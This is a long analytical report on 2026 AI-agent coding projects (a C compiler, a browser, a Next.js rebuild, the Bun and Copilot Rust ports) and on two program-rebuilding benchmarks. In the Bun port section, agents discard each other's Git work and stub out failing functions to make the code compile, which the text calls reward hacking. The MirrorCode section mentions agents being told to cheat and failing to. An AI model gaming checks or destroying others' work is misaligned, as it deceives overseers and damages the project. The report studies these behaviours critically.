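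One query took 7,432 seconds, about 98% of the SQLite test's total time, compared with 0.047 seconds for GCC's version. Without that query, the test would have been about 12 times slower than with unoptimised GCC. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the slowdown to memory traffic and the larger size of the program, but by its own estimates these account for a factor of about 8 to 12, and the query was 158,000 times slower. It also assumes that the query takes a billion steps, which no ordinary processor could finish in 0.047 seconds. More probably, the compiler mistranslated part of SQLite, making it use a far slower method that still gave the right answer. If so, this was a correctness bug that checking the output could not catch.

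*Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, tested the compiler on eight programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard test of processor speed. On average, the programs performed more than 70% worse than when compiled with GCC. One program crashed every time on an ARM processor.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

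### How it handled programs that the agents had not seen

Other people soon tried programs of their own. Within hours, a user made the first complaint, reporting that the "Hello world" example in the project's instructions would not compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. The compiler could not find two small files that programs need and that normally come with a compiler. The same kind of program worked on other machines, so the agents had evidently relied on how their own containers were set up.

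The compiler handled the core of the language much better. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) compared the two compilers on more than a dozen small tests. They agreed on how to arrange data in memory, on the special cases of decimal arithmetic, on functions that take any number of arguments, and on newer features of the language. Some of these are easy to get wrong. For example, a function with many arguments receives the first few in registers and the rest in memory, and its code has to read from both in the right order.

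A compiler should also reject programs that break the rules of C, and Claude's compiler did this poorly. The programmer wrote six faulty programs. GCC gave an error or a warning for each, while Claude's compiler caught only a missing semicolon and an undeclared variable. It gave no warning when a program stored text in a variable meant for whole numbers, or passed three values to a function that takes two. Shape of Code also found that it allowed arithmetic on whole data structures, which has no meaning in C.

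Shape of Code suggests that this gap arises because models learn from published code, which nearly always compiles and so includes few programs that a compiler should reject. Another possible explanation is that the agents' tests mostly checked whether valid programs worked. The tests seem the more likely cause, since models can describe C's rules, and this compiler does correctly reject a program that fails an explicit check written into its own code.

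Shape of Code points out that free tests exist for the 80 clauses of the C standard that require a compiler to issue an error or warning. Adding those tests to the harness and rerunning the agents would help settle the question.

The most demanding test used randomly generated programs. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, two of the standard tools for generating them, began with results that someone had posted on the project's website. Claude's compiler, which passed 99% of its usual tests, had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. In these cases the compiler reports no error but produces a program that gives a wrong answer.

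Regehr ran YARPGen until it found a failure, then used another tool to shrink the failing program to a few lines. He gave the result to Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, with GCC and a second trusted compiler for comparison and no other guidance. One of the 11 bugs Codex fixed concerned negative numbers. Unsigned numbers in C can't be negative, so converting −8 to a 32-bit unsigned type should give 4,294,967,288. Claude's compiler could treat the result as −8.

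After the 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs produced no failures. The Csmith result is better evidence because Codex had worked only from YARPGen's failures. At 95% confidence, each result puts the failure rate below about 1 in 67,000 for programs of that type. Both tools use only part of the C language, and Regehr expects more bugs in the parts they don't use.

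Regehr describes the bugs as the sort that a programmer makes by not reading the C standard closely, and doesn't recall ever finding one like them in GCC. He had thought it quite possible that the agents had built something so specialised for its tests that nobody could repair it, but eleven small fixes showed that it could be repaired, at least for this part of the language. The fixes are also some evidence against Carlini's view that the project was close to a ceiling, because a different model could still improve the compiler when it had small, exact examples of what was wrong. However, fixing such bugs is easier than adding a 16-bit code generator.

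### Lattner's review of the code

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system and its C compiler, Clang, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the project a milestone because the agents kept a consistent design across a whole system, whereas earlier tools had mostly written single functions. The first major change in the history sets out the whole basic structure, which is the classic one from textbooks. Lattner compares the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and sees nothing new in it.

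Lattner also found three kinds of fault:

- The part that generates machine instructions is crude and badly organised, and the optimiser rereads assembly code as text when it should work on the compiler's intermediate form.
- The parser, which works out the structure of the source code, recovers poorly from errors and gets some unusual cases wrong.
- The compiler appears not to read the system's header files, which describe the functions a program can use. It seems to have the parts that its tests need built in.

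Lattner considers the third fault the most serious, and a sign that the compiler won't work well beyond its tests. The evidence for his view is mixed. The error messages from the failed "Hello world" program point to lines inside the system's header file, so the compiler was reading that file but couldn't find two others. Regehr's results are also more encouraging than Lattner's forecast. Still, the faulty programs that compiled without a warning fit Lattner's broader point that the agents did well where they could measure success and poorly elsewhere.

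Shape of Code reports something similar about the optimiser. The compiler contains code for a standard optimisation that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but in a few trials the optimisation never took place. A test that checks only a program's answers would not reveal this, because the answers are the same either way.

Claude may also have relied on code it remembered from training. Carlini calls the compiler a "clean-room" implementation because the agents had no internet access, but the term usually means that the programmers have never seen the original code, and the compiler doesn't meet that standard. Lattner says that GCC and LLVM were clearly in Claude's training data and that Claude in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. Some names in the code come directly from LLVM. Shape of Code also suspected copying, but its search for a selection of the code's comments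 found no matches.

These findings are compatible, because a model can reuse a design without repeating the text. Lattner, who learned from GCC when building Clang, sees nothing wrong with that. But it makes success on a C compiler weak evidence that a model can build software for which no well-known examples exist.

### How much was the model and how much the harness

The agents wrote all of the compiler's code and planned their own day-to-day work. Shape of Code guessed that people had supplied detailed specifications and templates, but Carlini says the instructions were brief and the agents wrote the guides themselves. Earlier models failed on the same project, which also suggests that the model's ability was essential.

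Carlini's contribution was essential too. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who points out that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and get all sixteen agents unstuck. The clearest example is the Linux kernel, where sixteen agents made no more progress than one until Carlini worked out why they were stuck, which none of them had done, and changed the harness.

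A calculation in Shape of Code illustrates how much the tests mattered. The compiler has 351 files. If a model had a 99% chance of writing each one correctly and could not test and repair its work, all of them would be right only 0.99^351 = 2.9% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a file can be partly right, but a project of this size still depends on finding and fixing mistakes.

GCC provided test programs that its developers had built up over decades, a reference compiler for the kernel, and some of the tools for the x86 build. It was probably also in the model's training data. Few software projects have so much help available, so an agent team of the same ability might do much worse on most other projects of this size.

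Giving Opus 4.5 the final version of the harness would help to separate these influences, as would giving Opus 4.6 the same tests without GCC as a reference, but Carlini reports neither experiment.

Comparisons with human programmers are rough. Some enthusiasts compared the agents' two weeks with the 37 years of work on GCC, but Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive whom InfoQ quotes, replied that GCC already worked for the C of its day in 1987 and grew over the following decades with the language and the hardware. Regehr offers a fairer comparison with the computer scientist George Necula, who expected to write a program that reads and interprets C code in two weeks and was still fixing bugs a year later. Regehr thinks that many programmers could not write a compiler this capable in six months, but that people who work on production compilers would not find it useful even as a prototype.

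Anthropic was also testing its own product, and a striking result was good publicity. Carlini's post appeared on 5 February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was "brand new", as Willison noted in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Carlini listed the compiler's main faults and released the code, and outsiders have confirmed that it translates a wide range of C correctly. However, the one independent attempt described here to build the x86 kernel failed at the last step, and Carlini is the only source for the cost, the number of sessions and the performance of earlier models.

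## Other one-off projects: a browser, a web framework and large ports

Several companies reported other large coding projects in 2026. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, had its agents write a web browser called FastRender. Cloudflare, which runs websites for other businesses, rebuilt the web framework Next.js. Two teams ported existing programs, or translated them into another programming language. One team ported Bun, which runs JavaScript, and the other ported the software behind GitHub's Copilot agent. In all four cases, the people who reported the result had also chosen the project.

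| | FastRender | Next.js rebuild | Bun port | Copilot port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A working browser | A replacement that runs existing Next.js sites | The same program in Rust | The same program in Rust |
| Existing help | Disputed | Next.js's tests and documentation; the build tool Vite | The old program and its tests | The old program and its tests |
| People | One engineer; agents mostly unattended | One engineering manager, steering | One engineer, supervising | One lead engineer, with colleagues' help |
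| Time | About a week | Under a week | 11 days to pass the tests, at least 12 weeks to public release | 14.5 weeks |
| Model use | Trillions of tokens | $1,100 | $165,000 | $120,000 |
| Result | Displays pages, with visible faults | 94% of Next.js's features; experimental | Released; 19 known new bugs, since fixed | In production |

### FastRender

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor explains that it wanted to find out how far agents could get on projects that usually take human teams months. The browser began as a personal experiment by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, who was trying out Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, according to *FastRender*, a summary of an interview with Lin.

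A single agent could not handle the whole job, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a later Cursor post. Cursor's team at first thought that planning ahead would be too rigid, but they ended up with a hierarchy, which Willison (2026) describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Planner agents and sub-planners create tasks, worker agents carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is finished. For example, a planner might give page layout to a sub-planner, which might then assign one worker to position text in tables. By giving each worker a different task, planners can keep the workers from all getting stuck on one bug, as the C compiler's agents did.

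About 2,000 agents ran at once and saved more than 30,000 changes, totaling over a million lines of Rust. The project used trillions of tokens, on the order of a million per line, compared with about 21,000 per line for the compiler. The two counts may treat cached text differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The browser partly worked when Willison tried it in January 2026. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reprints his notes. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus icon floated near one of them, and the name on the browser tab was garbled.

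Critics objected to the description "from scratch" because many open-source libraries already exist for the parts of a browser, and using them makes the project much easier. Critics also asked how Cursor had tested the browser, and whether it had used Web Platform Tests, a large public collection of browser tests. The number of lines of code doesn't show whether the project used existing libraries or how it was tested.

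A much smaller project is better evidence of what the swarm contributed. Later that month, one engineer working with one agent built a browser in three days, using 20,000 lines of Rust. Willison (2026) called it "a very solid basic renderer" (the renderer is the part of a browser that draws the page). A basic renderer evidently doesn't need a million lines of code or thousands of agents. FastRender may handle more features, though, and a fair comparison would put both browsers through the same tests.

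### Cloudflare's version of Next.js

Next.js is a framework, ready-made code that developers build websites on. Sites built with it are awkward to run on Cloudflare's servers. An existing workaround, OpenNext, adapts the files that Next.js produces, but changes between versions of Next.js often break it. Cloudflare decided to write a replacement for Next.js, called vinext, that would accept the same website code and run on Vite, an established tool for building websites.

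*How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Faulkner, an engineering manager, built vinext with Claude. Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then gave it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and its tests. The code was merged if the tests passed. Otherwise, Claude received the errors and tried again. Other agents reviewed the changes. By the first evening, vinext had basic versions of both of Next.js's systems for matching web addresses to pages, and by the third day it could put working sites on Cloudflare's servers. The project took over 800 sessions, which cost about $1.40 each.

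Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* reports that Cloudflare's chief technology officer said no human hands had been on the keyboard. Faulkner's account is compatible with that, since AI wrote almost every line, but he also describes a large human role. Some of Claude's changes looked right but did not match what Next.js does. Faulkner regularly corrected Claude, set the priorities and decided when an approach was a dead end.

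Vinext has more than 1,700 small tests and 380 that run in a browser, including some taken directly from Next.js. Cloudflare's 94% figure is the share of Next.js's features that vinext covers, not the share that work correctly in every case. At launch, vinext could not generate pages in advance when building a site, which matters for sites whose content seldom changes.

Cloudflare also reported that vinext builds sites up to 4.4 times as fast as Next.js. Most of the speedup comes from Vite. With Vite 7, vinext built a test site in 4.64 seconds, 1.6 times as fast as Next.js, which took 7.38 seconds. With Vite 8, vinext took 1.67 seconds. The test used a single site with 33 page addresses, and Faulkner describes the results as directional.

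One customer was already using vinext for a US government site, CIO.gov. But The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* criticizes Cloudflare for waiting until the middle of its announcement, after the claims about speed and cost, to warn that vinext was experimental.

Cloudflare had tried to rebuild Next.js once before and failed. Faulkner attributes the later success to better models and doubts that the project would have been possible even a few months earlier. This is an impression, since he didn't rerun the project with an older model. He also credits thorough documentation (which Claude had seen in training), a large set of existing tests, and Vite. He thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of these four conditions had been missing.

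### The Bun port

Claude Code and many other tools run on Bun. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to free memory themselves. Mistakes in this caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that moving 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year. He decided to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do it.

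Bun's tests were a great help. They are in TypeScript, a language that Bun itself runs, so the same tests could check the Zig and Rust versions. On one version of Linux they make about 1.4 million individual checks. The port went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of stored data had to remain in memory.
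2. Sumner tried the method on three files. For each file, one agent translated it, two reviewed the translation, and another made corrections.
3. Up to 64 agents at once translated all 1,448 files in the same way. None of the code worked yet.
4. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got simple commands running, and then worked through the failing tests.

The reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled but would have freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

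The agents needed correction several times. Two minutes into the main translation, they began running Git commands that hid or discarded each other's work, so Sumner had Claude ban those commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which is reward hacking (getting a passing result without doing the intended work). They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours.

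On 14 May 2026 the Rust version passed every test on all six platforms, and Sumner merged it into Bun's main code. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. About 92% of the tokens they used were cached. The work cost around $165,000 at public prices, although Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner was using an Anthropic model.

Sumner lists 19 bugs that the port introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, a check called "assert" always runs the code inside it. Rust removes the similar "debug_assert!" from the finished program, along with any code inside it. One such check contained a step that Bun needed for refreshing web pages during development, so the feature worked in test versions but broke in finished ones. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, including a leak of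 about 3 megabytes every time a program used one of Bun's main functions.

机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026) reports that Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asked why the old bugs had survived if Bun's tests were so thorough. The 19 new bugs support his point, because they got past the same tests. Rust's compiler provides a second check that Zig lacked, but it can't fully check the roughly 4% of the new code in blocks marked "unsafe", most of which deal with parts of Bun written in other languages.

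Outsiders have confirmed some of Sumner's account and qualified the rest. Sumner said that Claude Code had used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found Bun 1.4.0 in a copy of Claude Code before its public release. On 27 July, Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun had not released the new version more than ten weeks after the merge. Unmerged changes from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Lockwood also noted that the $165,000 seems to exclude the cost of the servers that run Bun's tests, and that the story helps to justify Anthropic's valuation.

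Bun 1.4 was out by early September, after agents had spent months further testing and repairing the code, according to 新智元's *AI烧光16.5万美金，11天狂飙100万行代码！传统编程正走向终结* (2026). The often-quoted 11 days is therefore the time it took to pass the tests, and making the result fit for public release took several times as long.

### GitHub's Copilot port

The Copilot runtime is the harness behind GitHub's coding agents. Stephen Toub led its move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he describes the project as unaffordable before coding agents, and he thinks it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

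Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once, to avoid writing temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub replaced its Copilot runtime piece by piece and kept releasing new versions throughout (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). The team ran its existing whole-system tests against each new piece. Toub split large pieces among several agents, each with its own copy of the code. He used 15 agents for the part that manages sessions, according to Downie (2026) in *Making the migration affordable*.

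GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues connected the runtime to other software and reviewed changes. Nobody read all of the new code. The team merged it in 128 batches averaging more than 6,000 lines each. That came to nearly 8,000 lines a day, far more than a reviewer could read carefully.

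In GitHub's own measurements, the new runtime is 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it runs as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast when it runs inside another application, which is still optional.

The bill of about $120,000 comes to 15 cents a line. Bun cost 16 to 21 cents a line, depending on whether you count the lines merged in May or the lines in the code by July, and the C compiler cost about 20 cents. These figures are similar partly by chance, since the models and their prices differed. None of them includes anyone's salary.

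### Translation, new construction and supervision

A port is a more constrained job than a new program. In *The great software rewrite*, ghanemzadeh points out that the agent doesn't have to invent the product, because it can read a function in one language, write the equivalent in another and compare how the two behave. The old program also settles most design questions. It divides the work into manageable files, and a reviewer can compare each new file with the old one.

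Claude had to design new code for the Next.js rebuild, but Next.js already defined what that code should do. Even the agents building FastRender had public web standards to follow. The agents in these projects did not have to decide what the software was for or discover what its users wanted, so the projects provide little evidence about work that requires either.

Supervision also varied. Cursor's agents ran largely by themselves, while Sumner and Faulkner intervened whenever their agents went wrong. If Sumner had left his agents alone after the first two minutes, they might have kept discarding each other's work. The Bun port is therefore evidence of what Fable 5 can do when supervised by an expert who already knows the program well.

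Any of several differences could explain why Bun reached its users while FastRender remained a demonstration. Bun had more supervision, but it was also a translation, had far better tests, and used a stronger model released months later. The small browser that one engineer built with one agent is a closer comparison for FastRender, because the task was similar and the dates were close. It suggests that a person's guidance can replace a great deal of computation, though three days of one engineer's work is weak evidence for a general rule.

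### Successes that companies choose to publish

Of the four projects, Bun is the strongest evidence of what is possible, since anyone can install and run it. The Next.js rebuild is good evidence that one person can produce a large, usable framework in a week, but weaker evidence that the framework is ready for important sites.

None of the four reports gives a success rate, and companies have more reason to publicise projects that worked than projects they abandoned. Four published successes could come from five attempts with an 80% chance of success each, or from eighty attempts with a 5% chance each. The difference matters to anyone about to start a project, but a reader who sees only the successes can't tell which is true.

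The Bun port came close to being an unpublished failure. While it was under way, Sumner wrote in a comment, which the Hacker News user legerdemain later reposted, that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". The code was already public, so a failure would have left some trace, but the company would hardly have published a long article about it on its website. Failed attempts that companies make in private would leave no trace.

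Longer lists of successes don't show how many projects failed. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) names five companies that had recently rewritten large programs or begun to, including Shopify, Discord and X. The list comes from the companies' announcements, so it has the same gap. Most failures that became public did so because a success followed. Cursor described its failed attempts with a single agent when explaining why thousands of agents did better, and Cloudflare mentioned its earlier attempt at Next.js when announcing the one that worked.

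It is also hard to decide what counts as an attempt in a supervised project. Sumner's agents made several false starts, and each time Sumner changed the instructions and carried on. The port counts as one success in one attempt, but an unattended agent that made the same mistakes might have failed every time. A useful record would list each restart and human correction.

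## Benchmarks that ask an agent to rebuild an existing program

Companies choose which of their one-off projects to publish. A benchmark avoids this selection by fixing the list of projects in advance and counting every attempt. Between April and June 2026, two research groups released benchmarks in which an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The best model succeeded more than half the time on MirrorCode, from Epoch AI and METR, but every model failed every task at launch on ProgramBench, from researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard.

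### How the task works

The agent receives a program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation. It has to write new code that behaves the same way, and it decides how to organise that code. It has no internet access, and file permissions stop it from using a decompiler to turn the original program back into something like source code.

One of the programs in ProgramBench is DuckDB, a database that people control by typing commands. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, give an example of a test for it. A file lists two people, Alice with the value 100 and Bob with the value 200. The test loads the file into a table called my_data and enters this command:

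`SELECT name FROM my_data WHERE value > 150;`

The output should contain Bob but not Alice. An agent can learn this by making a similar file and trying the command on the real DuckDB. It then writes code to read the file, interpret the command and pick out the right rows. Finally, it runs its own version on the same input and compares the two outputs. It has to do the same for every other command that DuckDB accepts.

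Asking an agent to rebuild an existing program removes much of the vagueness that weakened SWE-bench. The original program defines the correct output for every input, so nobody has to interpret an issue description, and a computer can grade the work by comparing outputs. The tests check only the program's behavior, so an agent can't fail for giving a function the wrong name.

The original also proves that such a program can exist, but not that anyone could work out its behaviour from outside. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent can discover anything the tests check by running the same command on the original, but the agent has to think of the command first. Suppose a calculator prints a joke when the user types one particular eight-letter word. There are about 209 billion eight-letter strings, so if the documentation doesn't mention the word, an agent is very unlikely to find it. To be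 fair, a benchmark's tests need to stay close to what an agent can learn from the documentation and sensible experiments.

An exact copy also has to reproduce the original's bugs. One engineer who tried some of the MirrorCode programs by hand used a random input generator to look for odd cases, but still could not recall getting a perfect score. With some of the less polished programs, the engineer had to spoil a clean design to produce the same wrong answers. A rebuilt program can therefore be usable and still fail the benchmark.

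### MirrorCode

MirrorCode has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, programming language interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. METR, which funded the project and helped develop it, announced preliminary results for four programs in April (Rein, *MirrorCode*, 2026). Epoch AI announced the full benchmark on 26 June (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI took them from the original program's own tests, from real-world data, and from cases written with a language model's help. The agent's version has to match the original's output character for character, including error messages. A rebuilt DuckDB that returned the right data but drew the table's border differently would fail.

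The agent can see about two-thirds of the tests and can use a tool to run them on its code without ending the session. The rest, 34% on average, are hidden, so the agent can't succeed just by storing the answers to the tests it sees. An attempt counts as a solution only if it passes every test.

An agent might also cheat by having its code call the original program. To prevent this, the scoring system copies the agent's code to a separate environment without the original, runs it there, and compares the recorded outputs. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current harness.

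Epoch AI highlights the result for gotree, a program for working with the tree diagrams that biologists use to show how species are related. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case of a seldom-used command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect, but it counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule.

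Epoch AI believes, based on judgement rather than measurement, that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. If the engineer's version were as long as the original, finishing in 17 weeks would mean writing about 190 lines every working day, and finishing in 2 weeks would mean writing 1,600, which is extremely fast for code that has to match another program exactly. At 40 hours a week, the estimate is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent was somewhere between 6 and 49 times as fast.

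Many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 of model use per task, even when the task would take a person weeks. In MirrorCode, one attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Epoch AI cites that run to show how much it was willing to spend, not as a success.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that in the first full results, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. When a model failed a task, it usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. In *Import AI 466*, Clark quotes a more favorable count from the benchmark's paper, in which 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run that scored over 99%. That count includes any success by any model in any language, so it is good evidence of what was possible, but the percentages are a better guide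 to what to expect from a single attempt.

Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code. They also did badly on part of a mathematics package and on a library that authenticates email. But Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines of code. The Decoder reports that no model solved any program in the largest size group, which is hard to reconcile with the pkl result unless pkl belongs to a smaller group. Clark quotes the paper directly.

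Lines of code are only a rough guide to difficulty. The paper gives 87,000 lines for qsv_select, which only picks out and reorders the columns of a table. That figure presumably includes a lot of code from the larger toolkit that qsv_select belongs to.

Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses a harder version of the benchmark. It leaves out the ten smallest programs, and agents rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada, for a total of 30 tasks. Each model gets three attempts per task, with a limit of 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The model's score is the average share of perfect attempts. For example, a model that rebuilds a program perfectly in all three Go attempts but only one of three Ada attempts gets four out of six, or 67%, for that program.

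Leaderboard scores will look lower than the first results, even for the same model. If Opus 4.7 solved the ten smallest programs every time, and its 56% gave all 25 programs equal weight, it solved only about 27% of the other 15. The seven-day limit would also have stopped the 19-day run just over a third of the way through. The limit of 10 billion tokens is still high. An attempt that used them all would cost at least $2,000 at Fable 5.2's price for cached text. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as "not fully solved".

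### ProgramBench

Yang and colleagues wanted many more programs than anyone could prepare by hand, so they had agents do most of the work. The 200 open-source programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and the PHP language interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree, and the largest has 2.7 million.

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 prepared the tests for each program in several steps:

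1. It read the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, and then wrote tests of its own.
2. It measured which lines of the program ran during the tests, and wrote more tests to reach the remaining lines.
3. It revised tests that failed on the original program or checked too little, such as only whether the program exited without crashing.
4. The researchers' system discarded any test that the original did not pass every time, or that a dummy program could pass.

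The warnings about weak tests in the third step cut the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. The finished benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. About a fifth of the tests come from the programs' own developers. In a sample of 100 programs, the benchmark's tests ran about 80% of the lines of code on average, compared with 57% for the developers' tests alone. The benchmark's tests ran only 47% of FFmpeg's lines, so an agent could pass all of them and still get much of the program wrong.

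ProgramBench agents do not see any of the tests. They can use any programming language, and they work in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, with a limit of 1,000 steps and six hours.

At launch in May 2026, the researchers gave nine models one attempt at each of the 200 programs, and no model fully solved any of them. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six programs (3%). Opus 4.6 did so on five, too small a difference to rank the two models. Six of the nine models did not reach 95% on any program.

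In the logged runs, models approached the task very differently. Opus 4.7 spent about 23% of its steps trying out the original program and 49% writing code, alternating between the two. GPT-5.4 did nearly all its work in the first 30 steps and wrote almost all of its code in one go. It typically finished after 17 commands, at an average cost of 33 cents. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang described ProgramBench as a test of curiosity as well as engineering, because an agent that never tries a feature cannot copy it.

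A week after launch, GPT-5.5 solved the first task, cmatrix, a program that fills the screen with falling characters. Lieret (2026) reported that it succeeded at high and extra-high reasoning effort, writing the program in C in one case and Python in the other. That put the top score at one task in 200, or 0.5%. Yang called cmatrix one of the easiest tasks and guessed that a model would reach 80% in a year to a year and a half. The 0.5% score dates from May 2026, and companies have released much stronger models since, so it is a poor guide to what the best agents could do by the end of the year.

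### Why the results were so different

| | MirrorCode, first full results | ProgramBench, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25, vetted by hand | 200, prepared mostly by agents |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Limit per attempt | 1 billion tokens, except for the largest programs; no time limit | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Harness | Simple, with a tool for running the visible tests | Simple, with no tests to run |
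| Needed to solve a task | Every test passed | Every test passed |
| Opus 4.7's score | 56% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 took both tests, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. Program size can't explain it either, since more than half of ProgramBench's programs are smaller than gotree.

MirrorCode and ProgramBench have the same pass threshold, and relaxing it would not close the gap between their scores. In MirrorCode, failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. In ProgramBench, the best model reached 95% on only six programs. MirrorCode's individual tests are also stricter in one respect, because the output has to match exactly, whereas the DuckDB test only checks that one name is present and another is absent.

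**Visible tests** are probably the most important difference. They show the agent which features matter and whether its version of each one works. Suppose three of a program's tests use an obscure option, and the benchmark hides a random 34% of all tests. The agent then has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.34^3) of seeing at least one of the three. A ProgramBench agent never sees such a test and has to think of trying the option itself.

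Under an all-or-nothing rule, a few such gaps are enough to fail the whole program. If a rebuilt program had an independent 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, it would pass them all about once in 2,300 attempts. At 99.9% per test, it would pass them all 46% of the time. Real failures come in clusters, but the calculation shows how much an agent gains from finding and fixing its last few mistakes.

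**Budget** matters too, but mainly when the agent has a reason to use it. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench. All 200 attempts together cost about $760, only three times as much as its one attempt at gotree. Spending was low mostly because the agents chose to stop. Across all nine models, they submitted voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not hold them back.

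Further work might still have helped. A MirrorCode agent can see from a failing visible test that it hasn't finished, but a ProgramBench agent has to find its own mistakes and has little reason to go on once it stops finding them. Two models did run out of time, Opus 4.6 on 29 of the 200 programs and Sonnet 4.6 on five. The time limit might affect more agents if they were more persistent, since rebuilding gotree took more than twice as long as ProgramBench allows.

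Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On ProgramBench, Sonnet 4.6 spent seven times as much per program as Opus 4.7 and did slightly worse. In MirrorCode's preliminary results, Opus 4.6 used a billion tokens, at a cost of about $550, and failed to rebuild pkl. One of the benchmark's developers thought a larger budget might be enough. Opus 4.7 later succeeded, but the change of model alone could explain that. To isolate the effect of budget, researchers would have to test one model on the same program with several budgets.

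**Harness and settings** probably explain less. Both harnesses are simple, and although MirrorCode's uses compaction, most ProgramBench attempts were too short for it to matter. Reasoning effort may have mattered more. ProgramBench's launch results used each company's default settings, and GPT-5.5 solved cmatrix with the effort turned up. But GPT-5.5 was also newer than any model tested at launch, so it is hard to tell whether the higher effort or the newer model helped.

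**Unfair tasks** are another possible cause, because the agent that wrote ProgramBench's tests could read the source code and the agents taking them could not. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no tests that use an option or command missing from the documentation. They also identified five programs where tests could plausibly depend on details such as how the program rounds decimals, and found no such tests.

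A critic disputes this for at least one task, seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. The tests reportedly use two commands that are missing from the agent's documentation, one that finds runs of a repeated letter and one that counts short patterns. If so, a perfect score would require a lucky guess. Another user looked at the files supplied for FFmpeg and found little more than a short introduction that refers readers to the online documentation, which the agent can't reach. The agent can still make FFmpeg list its options, but that doesn't explain how to decode a video format.

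MirrorCode's developers spent much of their time removing programs that seemed unfair, so a failure on MirrorCode is more informative than one on ProgramBench. But the 56% applies to programs that people had picked as feasible, and success on a random sample of software would probably be lower.

Unfair tasks could permanently keep ProgramBench's top score well below 100%. They are a weak explanation for a score of zero, because nearly every task would have to be unfair, including the small utilities. GPT-5.5's success on cmatrix shows that at least one task was fair. Giving ProgramBench agents two-thirds of the tests and measuring how much their scores rise would help show how much unfairness matters.

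### Whether the models remembered the code

All of these programs are open source, so the models probably saw their code in training. This hardly weakens ProgramBench's launch result, since the agents failed despite any help from memorized code. It is a more serious problem for MirrorCode, where agents often succeeded.

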